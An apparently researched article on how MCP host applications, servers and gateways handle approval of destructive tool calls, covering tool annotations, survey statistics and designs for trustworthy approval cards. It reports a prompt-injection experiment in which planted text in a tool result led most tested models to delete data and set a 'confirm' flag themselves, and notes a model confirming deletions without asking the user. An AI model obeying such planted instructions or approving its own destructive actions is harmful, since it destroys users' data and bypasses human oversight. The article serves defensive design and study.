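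A model or a set of rules can also classify the function. PolicyLayer, a company that sells policy checks for tool calls, claims to have classified over 18,000 tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas, as a check on what servers declare. Results from Yao and colleagues suggest that simple rules would miss many destructive tools. Their software looked for destructive verbs in names, warnings in descriptions, existing annotations and confirmation code. The 40 repositories they checked in full contained 319 destructive tools, of which the software found 188 in the code and flagged only 54 as possibly destructive.

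Language models that read the source code did much better. In a sample of 60 tools, two human annotators were sure whether 56 were destructive, and the models' classifications matched theirs for 51 of those. For the other five, the models classified an action as destructive that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. In a product, these errors would cause needless approval prompts.

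A model that classified tools from a specification would have less information and couldn't infer a side effect the specification leaves out, such as an email to the customer. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers explicitly disclose in a tool's description any behaviour that changes data. That would help both the agent and a classifier, but a classifier that reads only descriptions can't detect when a developer has left such behaviour out.

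### The dispute over trusting a hint

The server supplies the hints, and a malicious server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. When MCP's developers discussed the original proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

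As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, part of the reference documentation for its Java development kit, comes closer to Hosmer's position by stating that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

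The defaults strengthen Hosmer's argument. All four are already cautious, so `destructiveHint: true` adds no information for a host application that follows them. An annotation adds information only when it departs from a default, for instance by marking a tool read-only or non-destructive, and a server built to deceive would make those same claims. A warning from an untrusted server is useful only if the host application doesn't apply the defaults, and in that case a false warning causes nothing worse than a needless prompt.

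The best reason to keep hints is that many servers are trustworthy, and the danger comes from a model that misreads a task or follows an instruction planted in a web page. Hints from such servers help guard against these errors. A company that runs its own servers can trust their hints and let read-only tools run without an approval prompt. A policy engine can also use hints alongside other evidence. The blog post recommends using hints in these ways but relying on firm controls, such as sandboxing or network restrictions, for anything developers need to guarantee.

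This seems right, provided that the host application has some basis for deciding which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it. Even an honest company's server can label tools incorrectly. For example, its converter may label a tool read-only because the specification lists a GET, even though that GET sends a message.

### How many tools have hints, and how accurate they are

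The official MCP registry lists servers but not their tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found none in the registry's 72,606 version records. Researchers therefore have to contact the servers or read their code to count annotations.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install and run on their own machines. Only 195 started and responded, and 194 of these offered at least one tool. Of those, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none. Of the 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a smaller, hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so surveys of well-known servers probably overstate how common annotations are.

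In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in July 2026. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set every hint on each of them, mostly from one template. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%, nearer to Afsar's result. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18%.

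These counts include labels that carry little information. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were explicitly marked destructive. Yao and colleagues checked 40 repositories and found that about a fifth of the tools were destructive. The gap suggests that few developers use the hint as a warning, but it doesn't measure false labels, because the two samples differ and a tool without the hint counts as destructive by default.

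None of these surveys tested whether the labels were true. The closest evidence is a calculation by Yao and colleagues, who paired destructive tools with host applications and assumed that every application requested approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool would run without approval because its annotations wrongly declared it safe and its server didn't request approval either. When they added destructive tools that their software had failed to flag, the share rose to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may be correct, since the models used to classify the tools sometimes labeled reversible actions as destructive.

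By the same calculation, the existing annotations would eliminate few unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the software had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, users would still face a prompt in 82.6% of pairs with end-user applications. The share could differ for non-destructive tools in general, because these ones had looked risky. Still, missing and over-cautious labels currently seem much more common than falsely reassuring ones, which are more dangerous because under this rule they remove the prompt entirely.

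### One label for every call

Even an accurate label describes the whole tool rather than the particular call a person is approving. Depending on its arguments, `update_contact` can erase most of a record or change one digit of a phone number, and it has the same hints in both cases. The problem is worse for `invoke_tool` and other tools that cover a whole API. An accurate label for such a tool has to reflect the worst call it can make, so a host application that follows the label will ask the person to approve every lookup too.

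A fixed label also can't reflect which other tools are in use. A tool that searches a user's email is fairly harmless by itself. The writer Simon Willison points out that an agent becomes vulnerable to data theft when it can read private data, encounters untrusted content, and can send information out. An attacker can then get the agent to send the private data elsewhere by planting an instruction in, say, a calendar event. The three abilities may come from different servers, none of which can detect the others' tools.

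Several draft proposals would extend the labels. One, by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations for trust and sensitivity, partly so that a host application can detect dangerous combinations. Another would add a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of that proposal because he couldn't see how the new labels would change a client's behavior.

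None of the proposals described here would add a field for the HTTP method. A developer could already put the method in `_meta`, a part of the tool definition that accepts custom entries, but ordinary host applications would ignore an entry they didn't recognise.

The proposal that deals most directly with arguments is *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025). It proposes a new message, `tools/resolve`, that a host application could send before the call. The message would contain the arguments the agent intends to use, and the server would reply with metadata for that particular call. For example, the server could report that `invoke_tool` is read-only when the inner tool is a contact lookup, and destructive when it is `update_contact`. The host application could then ask for approval only in the second case.

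A server could in principle label `update_contact` according to whether the arguments leave out fields that the record currently has. It would have to read the record first, as it would to preview the change. The trust problem would remain, because a dishonest server could label a call harmless and then do something else.

`tools/resolve` and the two broader proposals were still drafts in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The charter set up a group, led by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, to consider them together. It lists whether annotations should be able to change between calls as an open question. The group can only make recommendations, so any change to the protocol still has to go through the normal proposal process.

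## When people are asked, and what the prompt shows them

An accurate label on a tool helps the user only if some program stops the call and asks the user to approve it. The host application can ask before it forwards the call, or the server can ask through elicitation. Yao and colleagues examined the source code of both applications and servers. They found that, under default settings, neither reliably asks a person in 60.7% of the combinations of destructive tool and open-source application that they studied.

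### What servers do before a destructive call

The researchers started from the official MCP registry and kept the 17,554 GitHub repositories that were public, unarchived, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 more at random, and read the code without running it. A rule-based program picked out tools that looked destructive. The researchers drew 366 of these tools, and two language models from different companies labelled each one separately. A third model settled disagreements.

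A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models classified 269 tools as destructive. The invented `update_contact` would also count, since it can wipe most of a customer's record.

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it doesn't label the tool destructive | 70% |
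| Nothing, but it labels the tool destructive | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host application can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (the first two rows combined, 95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the two rows is much less certain, because the interval for the first row alone runs from 43% to 88%. The estimates allow for the many destructive tools that the rule-based program missed.

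Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and in 19 of those 36 the server asks the user by default before a destructive action. These 19 repositories contain 168 tools that ask in this way. If the host application can't relay the question, 38 of the tools stop without acting, 30 act anyway, and 100 fall back to a flag that the model can set.

### Why a confirmation flag is not approval

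A typical flag is an extra argument called `confirm`. The server refuses the first call and replies that the caller must set `confirm` to true. The model reads the reply and tries again, as in this invented example:

```json
{ "name": "delete_contact",
  "arguments": { "contactId": 4812, "confirm": true } }
```

The server receives the same message whether or not the model asked the user in between. Some servers return a preview and a token (a code to send back) in place of the flag. This has the same weakness, because the model can send the token back without asking the user.

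Yao and colleagues tested the flag with a small server that stored notes. In each test, the agent had to show the stored notes and remove the one called "old draft". The returned list also contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025". They ran the tests with five low-cost models and four *developer kits*, the code libraries programmers use to build their own agents.

Four of the five models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs. All 180 attempts succeeded when the server had no flag. When the server had a flag that the planted text didn't mention, the models set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts, so the flag stopped about a quarter of them. When the text named the flag, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded.

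The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried to delete the tax records. But when it deleted the note the user had asked it to delete, it set `confirm` to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without asking the user. The success rates may be lower with stronger models, but the server still could not determine whose decision the flag represents.

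### What host applications do by default

The study covers 41 open-source projects (25 applications and 16 developer kits). An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation of each application, or in the simplest documented use of each kit. A second agent from a different company repeated this for 20 of the projects, matching the first agent's result each time.

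| Default for an ordinary MCP tool call | Applications | Developer kits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decide from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Let a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven applications that ask for approval are VS Code, Zed, Continue, Jan, Crush, Kimi Code CLI and Gemini CLI. The sixteen without an approval step include the coding agents Cline and OpenHands, the chat programs LibreChat and Open WebUI, and the workflow tools n8n and Dify.

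A few of the sixteen have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, prompts the user when a call involves a blacklisted shell command or the path to a file that holds credentials, but it would let an agent delete a customer's contact record without a prompt.

Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the approval prompt in the default mode with a language model's judgement.

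The result for developer kits is less alarming than it looks, because their makers leave approval to the programmer who builds the final product. Of the 16 kits, 12 offer either an approval option or a general way to intercept calls, so a product built on one of them may well ask its users for approval. But the programmer has to add that step, and the simplest examples in the documentation don't include it.

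The researchers also ran seven of the projects to check their reading of the code. Five of them, the coding agent opencode and four developer kits, deleted a test note without asking anyone. The other two, Crush and Codex CLI (OpenAI's command-line coding agent), each showed a dialog, and cancelling it prevented the deletion.

### Combining the two sides

To estimate how often a person is asked to approve a destructive action, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application. The application prompts the user in 31.9% of the pairs. The server prompts the user in another 2.9%, through elicitation or a separate channel such as a web page, and refuses in 0.4%. Qwen Code's classifier accounts for 3.9%. In the remaining 60.7%, there is no approval step between the model's request and the action.

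Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step. Together, the servers lower the unapproved share from that level by only about three percentage points.

The figure therefore depends heavily on which applications are included. Adding the 16 developer kits raises it to 74.9%. Adding seven closed-source products, among them Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers it from 60.7% to 47.5%. It would fall about that far if all seven asked before practically every destructive call. The researchers classified these products from their documentation because they couldn't read the source code.

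The 60.7% figure counts each application equally, however many people use it, so it is not a share of actual calls. It describes default settings, which users can change by turning prompts on, or by choosing "always allow" to turn them off.

The models' labels are another source of error. Human annotators checked 60 tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. The models had labelled some reversible or harmless actions as destructive, and correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

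### Three ways to change the defaults

The researchers also calculated what would happen under different defaults. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of pairs with a destructive tool. The last column is a share of pairs whose tool the rule-based program flagged but the models judged not destructive.

| Default for the 25 applications | Runs without approval | Server refuses | User asked about a non-destructive tool |
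|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless annotations mark the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Support for elicitation everywhere would achieve little because most destructive tools never use it.

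If servers refused, nothing would run unapproved, but most destructive tools would be unusable in most applications. Servers would also refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host application, because the server can't detect that approval.

The prompting rule does far better than either, and Yao and colleagues recommend it to the makers of applications and kits. They note that an application could skip the prompt only for read-only tools, so that it would also prompt for destructive tools wrongly marked as non-destructive.

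The objection to the rule is that it would prompt users about non-destructive tools in more than twice as many pairs as now, and people who see many needless prompts may stop reading them. The calculation counts a prompt as an approval step whether or not anyone reads it, so the drop to 5.4% is the most the rule could achieve. The benefit to users depends on how they respond to the extra prompts, which the study didn't test.

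### A wider count of applications

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covered many more projects in less depth. The researchers collected 1,723 applications from GitHub that use MCP servers and have at least ten stars. A language model then classified each one from its most relevant files. Of the 1,714 projects that could be classified, it found that 638 (37.2%) have a step that blocks a tool call until the user responds. The model's labels were 98.3% accurate across all the features studied when compared with 50 projects that the researchers had labelled by hand.

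In the smaller study, eight of 25 applications (32%) have a rule-based approval step by default. The two percentages are close but measure different things, because Majeed and colleagues checked whether the code contains an approval step, while Yao and colleagues checked whether one is on in a fresh installation.

Majeed and colleagues describe the chat program 5ire as asking the user to allow a tool always, never or once, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. Both can be right if the approval step exists but starts switched off, or the two teams may have looked at different versions.

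The mix of projects also differs. Only 68.7% of the larger sample are assistants for end users, and the rest are developer tools and infrastructure, where an approval prompt may make less sense.

Majeed and colleagues much more often found a setting that lets the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. In 77.2% of the projects, the application has this setting and checks it at each call. Once a tool is on, it runs without further prompts unless the application also has an approval step. A user who switched on `update_contact` would be allowing every future change to every customer before seeing any of those changes.

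A fifth of the projects had neither control. NextChat, for example, passes the model's request straight to the tool and writes a line to a log. ChatMCP, by contrast, opens a dialog that stays on the screen until the user allows or cancels the call.

### What current prompts contain

The host application asks before the server has built the API request, so an ordinary MCP prompt can include the HTTP method and address only if they appear in the tool's name, description or arguments. (Platforms that send the API request themselves are in a better position.)

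The table covers seven widely used products. "Not confirmed" doesn't mean that a prompt leaves the item out.

| Product | When it asks about an MCP tool, by default | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Claude Desktop and Claude Code | Before nearly every destructive call | Not confirmed |
| VS Code | Before ordinary calls, except to tools marked read-only and to sandboxed servers | Not confirmed |
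| Cursor | Before nearly every destructive call | Tool name, server, and arguments behind an arrow. Description not confirmed |
| Codex CLI | Depends on the tool's annotations | Server. Tool name, description and arguments not confirmed |
| Gemini CLI | Before every ordinary call | Not confirmed |

The evidence here is an entry in *Agent IDE*, an unofficial copy of Codex CLI's code. The entry changed the prompt to name the MCP server a tool comes from, instead of saying only "This app". This helps the user tell apart tools that share a name.

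When other developers build products on Claude, they decide what the prompt shows. Documentation from Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a function that the developer writes and that runs whenever a tool needs approval. The function receives the tool's name and input. The developer could display both in full or show only a button that says "Continue".

VS Code skips the approval prompt for tools marked read-only, so if a converter had put that mark on a GET that sends a message, the call would run without approval.

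### Missing names and arguments in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had two faults that removed information from its approval prompts. Its users described both on the company's forum.

In October 2025, a user reported in *"MCP Tool" instead of the actual tool name* that Cursor's prompts sometimes showed only "MCP Tool" as the tool's name. The real name usually appeared after a wait, but not always. Cursor's staff suspected that the prompt appeared before the name had loaded.

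A user with a few dozen tools described the same problem in *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*. The prompt read "Calling MCP tool", without naming the tool, and offered to run it or add it to the list of allowed tools. Someone in a hurry could have given a tool lasting permission without knowing which tool it was.

The staff called this a known issue and expected an improvement in a coming release. Both threads closed automatically without anyone reporting a fix. Users who posted about other problems in July 2026 could see tool names in their prompts, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the fault was fixed, because it had always been intermittent.

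The second fault removed the arguments from the approval prompt. According to Cursor's documentation, users could "click the arrow next to the tool name to see arguments". In *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, users of versions from 3.10 to 3.15.6 reported that the arrow was gone. For one user of a database server, the prompt showed "running execute_sql in supabase" but not the SQL command, which the user could inspect only after it had run. The tool name is the same whether the command reads a table or deletes it.

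Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and explained in *Reading content of mcp tool calls* that a recent change to the tool call display had removed the arguments. They said the "Detailed" display setting wouldn't bring them back.

In Cursor's automatic review mode, a model checks each call, and Cursor prompts the user if the model blocks it. One user wanted to read a document before the agent created it, but the prompt contained only the reviewing model's statement that the call would create a document and had a side effect.

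As a stopgap, the staff advised users to keep risky tools off the "Always Run" setting and to ask the agent to state the exact command before calling the tool. This may catch an honest mistake. But the statement is ordinary text, and nothing ensures that the call matches it. An agent acting on a planted instruction could describe a harmless query and then send a different one.

A user reported that the arguments had returned in version 3.15.12, a nightly test build dated 7 August 2026. The staff had promised to post when they had news, but they haven't confirmed the fix in the thread, and no one there has said which regular release includes it.

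### Annotations in prompts

MCP's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that no client showed tool annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent to such filtering in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

It is unclear whether the statement about prompts still holds, because in their later study Yao and colleagues recorded whether a prompt appears but not its wording. They did find that in 39 of the 41 projects, labelling a tool destructive made no difference to whether the user was prompted. Unless the wording has changed since March, the user of an application that prompts would see the same question for a tool labelled destructive as for one labelled additive.

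### How Codex CLI treats missing annotations

Codex CLI is the only application in the study that follows a fixed rule based on annotations. Yao and colleagues report that it prompts the user unless the annotations mark a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world (confined to its own system). It therefore prompts the user for any tool without annotations.

In early 2026, by contrast, Codex CLI ran a tool without a prompt if the tool set no hints. An unofficial copy of its code includes a change by colby-oai (2026), *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, that made Codex CLI ask if a tool was explicitly labeled as destructive, or if it was explicitly labeled both as not read-only and as reaching outside systems.

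Here is how the two rules would treat `update_contact`, assuming that the later one fills in missing hints from MCP's defaults:

| Hints set on `update_contact` | Rule of February 2026 | Rule that Yao and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| None | No prompt | Prompt |
| `destructiveHint: true` | Prompt | Prompt |
| Only `destructiveHint: false` | No prompt | Prompt |
| `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false` | No prompt | No prompt |

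The two rules give different answers only when a hint is missing. The February code treated a missing hint as no sign of danger. This difference affects many tools, since most of those in Afsar's random sample had no annotations.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed how it treated missing hints between the two versions. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still described prompts for tools that "advertise" side effects, which fits the February rule. By 24 July, *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, described Codex CLI as using the protocol's defaults when a tool has no annotations.

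Settings may explain part of the difference, however. Vaughan was writing about a new mode called `writes`, which lets read-only tools run and prompts for the rest. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Codex* dates the first approval defaults for individual custom servers to a 20 April release, and OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* lists `auto`, `prompt` and `approve` as the possible values for these defaults. Two people using the same version and the same tool can therefore get different results if their settings differ.

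Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but a setting called `auto_review` sends eligible ones to a reviewing agent instead. According to OpenAI, this agent checks for destructive actions and attempts to send private data out, among other risks. It can let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed, and it refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. This is a stronger safeguard than a `confirm` flag because a separate agent makes the decision, but no person sees the call.

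Codex CLI appears to refuse a call when nobody is available to approve it. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it blocked the deletion of a note whenever it ran without an interactive user. The record can wrongly show that a user cancelled the call. In *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, a user of a test version described calls that failed in such a run, including a search of OpenAI's documentation, with the error message "user cancelled MCP tool call".

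## Showing the real request before it is sent

For a generated tool, the host application shows the approval prompt, but the MCP server or a gateway holds the record of which API request the tool sends. To show the real request, a developer has to either pass that record to the host application for display in the prompt or have the server or gateway ask the user for approval.

The record is often already in a readable form. *List Generated MCP Tools*, from the API gateway company API7, documents an administrator command that returns every tool the gateway generated from an OpenAPI specification, with the tool's name, HTTP method, path and description. For the invented contact service, the command would list `updateContact` with PUT and `/contacts/{contactId}`. The person approving a call wouldn't see this list, because the command needs an administrator's token and isn't part of MCP.

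The command works only for tools that the gateway generated. If the gateway forwards calls to someone else's MCP server, it has no mapping to show, and the command returns an error.

The table compares four ways to get the request in front of the approver.

| Route | What it needs | What the approver can see at best | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server publishes the method and path with the tool | A converter that adds them and a host application that displays them | The method and a path with blanks in it | Tools that cover many endpoints |
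| The server asks through elicitation | A host application that supports elicitation | The full request and its known effects | The server's author may write a vague question |
| The gateway that sends the request also shows the prompt | A gateway that every call must pass through, with its own way to reach the user | The full request and its known effects | Calls that the gateway only forwards to another MCP server |
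| The host application reads the OpenAPI specification | The same specification and settings that produce the request | The method, path and inputs | The application's developer may leave these out of the prompt |

### Publishing the method and path with the tool

The easiest change is for the converter to include the method and path in the tool's title, as in "Update a contact (PUT /contacts/{contactId})". The converter already has both when it writes the title and description, and the protocol wouldn't need to change. The new title would also indicate to the model that the call replaces the record.

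API7's gateway sometimes includes the request's method and path in the tool's description, but only if the provider wrote neither a summary nor a description of the operation. Otherwise it uses the summary, or the provider's longer description if there is no summary. One of the open-source converters on Glama has a similar rule. With either tool, an approver is more likely to see the method if the provider documented the operation badly.

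When a converter puts the method and path in a tool's title or description, the person sees them only if the host application shows that text in the approval prompt, which MCP doesn't require. The converter could instead put them in the tool definition's `_meta` entries, but the developers of host applications would first have to agree on names for those entries.

The text published with a tool is the same for every call, so it contains `{contactId}` rather than an actual ID such as 4812. It also leaves out the server address unless the converter adds it, and an administrator who renames the tool or rewrites its description may remove the HTTP method. Tools such as `invoke_tool` and `execute` have no single method or path to publish. The draft `tools/resolve` message could solve this by letting the server describe a particular call. With either the published text or `tools/resolve`, the approver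 relies on the server's honesty, as with MCP's hints.

### Asking through elicitation

A server that asks for approval through elicitation can work out the API request first and include all of it in the question. It can also look up the affected record and describe what will change.

The quality of the question depends entirely on the server's author. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that MCP's Python development kit passes the server's elicitation text to the host application unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, so the question can't have included the amount or the account.

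The server can also send a link to its own approval page. Cloud 66, a service for deploying and managing applications, does this for a few dangerous tools. According to Cloud 66's *Approving sensitive MCP actions*, an agent that tries to delete an application receives a one-time link, which the user opens in a browser. The page shows the program that sent the request, the action, the account, the application and the IP address the request came from. To allow the deletion, the user clicks a button and completes two-factor authentication.

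Cloud 66 builds this page from the tool's actual arguments and tells users to rely on it rather than on the agent's description. The page uses the application's familiar name, which is more useful to most people than an identifier in a path. The documentation doesn't mention an HTTP method. That matters less here than it would for a generated tool, because Cloud 66 runs the service itself and can describe the deletion directly.

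Cloud 66's protected tools fail if the host application doesn't support elicitation. This is safer than going ahead without an answer, as some of the servers described earlier do. Cloud 66 protects only three tools this way. Others that change things, such as `create_deployment`, run immediately if the user's permissions allow them.

The July revision of MCP makes this approach somewhat harder to implement. The original call no longer stays open while the user answers, as Körbächer explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). The server therefore has to either store the API request it prepared or rebuild it, and a rebuilt request might differ from the one the user saw.

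### A gateway that shows its own prompt

A gateway that sends the API request can ask the user directly for approval, for example on a web page or a phone. The host application then needs no special feature, and the text of the question never passes through the agent.

Kodathala and colleagues built a research prototype of such a gateway, called ASU. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. The gateway turns the call into a standard record that lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as write, delete, send or pay), the arguments with their types, and every recipient or address. It then checks a policy to decide whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If it asks, it builds a card from the record, which the user opens on their phone. The agent receives only a reference number. If the user approves, the gateway runs the call it stored.

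ASU also rejects any call with an argument that the tool's schema doesn't list, such as an undeclared `dry_run: true`, which FastMCP drops by default.

This route requires more setup than the others. The gateway needs the API's credentials, and the agent must have no other way to reach the API, or some calls will go through without a prompt. Someone also has to write a schema and a policy for each tool. ASU takes the kind of effect from that policy, so if the policy classed `update_contact` as an ordinary write, the card would not show that fields would be lost.

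The published examples of ASU's card don't show the HTTP method or the endpoint. A gateway that also generates the tools, like API7's, could add both from its own list.

### A host application that reads the specification

Some platforms read the OpenAPI specification themselves, so they have the method and path before they ask the user to approve a call. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, for example, a developer supplies the specification and can mark an operation with `x-requireConfirmation` to require confirmation. Confirmation is off by default, according to Amazon's *Define OpenAPI schemas for your agent's action groups in Amazon Bedrock*.

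When the agent chooses a marked operation, Bedrock sends the details to the developer's application and waits. The user can then confirm or deny the action, as AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains. AWS's *ApiInvocationInput* shows that the details have separate fields for the API path, HTTP method, parameters and request body. Because the body is separate, the application can tell whether `status: "inactive"` selects contacts or changes them. But the path and method are optional, and there is no field for the server's address, so these details don't distinguish a test system from the live one.

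The user may not see the request's method and path before approving it. In the example from AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an assistant asks an employee to confirm a request for three days off, and the application's developer decides how the question appears, including whether it shows the method and path.

The path in the confirmation may also differ from the one in the final request. AWS's *Handle fulfillment of the action* describes an option to pass the action to a Lambda function, a program that the developer writes and AWS runs. If that program calls another API, Bedrock's confirmation details don't describe the second call. With another option, return of control, the application lets the user correct the values in a form and then carries out the action itself. An application that builds the request can show all of it, including the server's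 address.

AWS renamed Bedrock Agents to Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing agents still work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, its successor, AgentCore, makes the same kinds of operations available as MCP tools through a gateway. The program that shows the approval prompt may then again receive only a tool name and arguments, which was the original problem.

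Microsoft 365 Copilot can also use an API's OpenAPI specification. Microsoft says that once a user has agreed to connect a plug-in, GET operations run without further prompts. For other methods, Copilot shows the data it is about to send and asks the user to allow or decline. The documentation doesn't mention showing the method or the address.

The plug-in's developer can write the question that Copilot shows the user. Microsoft's example is "Do you want to allow searching for budgets?" If the developer doesn't write one, Copilot uses the function's description. Either way, the wording is the same for every call. For `update_contact`, Copilot might show "Update a contact?" with the new phone number. The user could check the number but would see no sign that the update would erase the other fields.

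For tools from an MCP server, Copilot relies on `readOnlyHint` to decide whether it can skip the prompt. The makers of other host applications could try to find the real request by looking up the tool in the provider's public OpenAPI specification. This would often work if the tool kept its operationId. It would fail if the tool was renamed or the specification doesn't describe it correctly, and it could show the wrong server if the converter's settings override the address. Showing a wrong address may be worse than showing none, because the approver has a reason to believe it.

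Of the four routes, elicitation and the gateway's own prompt can show the most, because the program that generates the prompt has access to the request. Publishing the method and path is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and helps in host applications that display descriptions.

### Rules for drawing the card

A system that has the real request can still show the person an unclear approval prompt. Kodathala and colleagues have a standard for these prompts, which they call *trusted rendering*. It requires code that the agent can't influence to compute every part of the prompt from the call itself, except for one area marked as the agent's explanation. Two different calls must also produce two different prompts.

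In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to a second address. The agent's description correctly mentions the boss, the file and the subject but leaves out the blind copy. The card lists both addresses in its title because the gateway takes them from the call.

ASU's card follows six rules. The second column of the table applies them to the contact service.

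| Rule | Example for the contact service |
|---|---|
| Put values in quotation marks and show their types | The text `"true"` looks different from the yes/no value `true` |
| Make invisible characters visible, and mark where a long value has been shortened | A stray invisible character in a pasted phone number shows up as a marker |
| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | The title includes the address of any customer whom the call emails directly |
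| Keep argument names apart from the card's own labels | The new number appears as `arg.phone` in a separate list |
| Flag code written into the call | The card warns that an argument contains a program |
| Fold away the agent's explanation and mark it as untrusted | The user can open it, under a label saying that it may be false |

ASU applies the rule about code to commands that pass a program to an interpreter such as Python. Extending it to the `code` argument of Cloudflare's `execute` tool would make sense. The rule about argument names matters less for a generated tool with a fixed schema, since the names come from the specification, but a provider can choose confusing names too.

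Printing a 3,000-word message in full on the card would push the recipient off a phone's screen, but shortening it could hide an important sentence. ASU shortens long values, offers a button to expand them, and adds a line to the card's list of risks.

Most toolkits for building agents leave the design of the approval card to the developer. Kodathala and colleagues read the code and documentation of ten and found that only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ships a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of values. A developer using one of the other toolkits could still build a good card.

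Trusted rendering protects the user from a mistaken or manipulated agent, but only if the gateway is trustworthy. It also shows only the call, not its effects. Under these rules, a card for `update_contact` would correctly list the contact's number and the new phone number. It would omit the erased fields and the email to the customer, because neither is in the call. To show them, the gateway has to get the information from another source.

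### The card for `update_contact`

In the earlier phone-number example, the call to `update_contact` erases the rest of the customer's record. A prompt that shows only the tool's name looks like this:

```text
Allow this tool to run?

    update_contact

    [ Refuse ]   [ Allow ]
```

Here is an invented card for the same call. The right-hand column gives the source of each line.

```text
REPLACE the whole record of contact 4812 at api.example.com
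Erases 3 fields. Emails "ana@example.org".

REQUEST                                            SOURCE
Tool      update_contact                           Tool call
Method    PUT                                      Request
Address   https://api.example.com/v2/contacts/4812 Request
System    LIVE                                     Gateway settings
Sends     arg.phone: "555-0142" (text)             Request

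KNOWN EFFECTS
Changes   phone, now "555-0199"                    Preview
Erases    name, now "Ana Silva"                    Preview
          email, now "ana@example.org"             Preview
          address, now "12 Mill Lane"              Preview
Emails    The customer, about the change           Specification
          Sent to "ana@example.org"                Preview

AGENT'S EXPLANATION (untrusted, may be false)      Agent
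          [ Show ]

          [ Refuse ]   [ Allow ]
```

The lines marked "Request" are the most reliable, provided that the program that draws the card also sends the request unchanged. The host application can't produce these lines by itself, except for the new phone number.

The request includes the server's address, but a person may not know whether `api.example.com` is the live system or a test copy. The word "LIVE" on the card comes from a label someone added to the gateway's settings. If nobody has labelled the address, the card should read "Not known". Defaulting to "test" would be dangerous if someone later pointed the gateway at the real database.

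The line about the email comes from the default for `notify` in the specification and is only as reliable as the specification. If the provider hadn't documented the email, the card would leave it out, which is why the heading reads "Known effects".

The request and the specification together show which fields the call could erase, but the gateway has to read contact 4812's record to find out which of them are filled in.

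### Previews and dry runs

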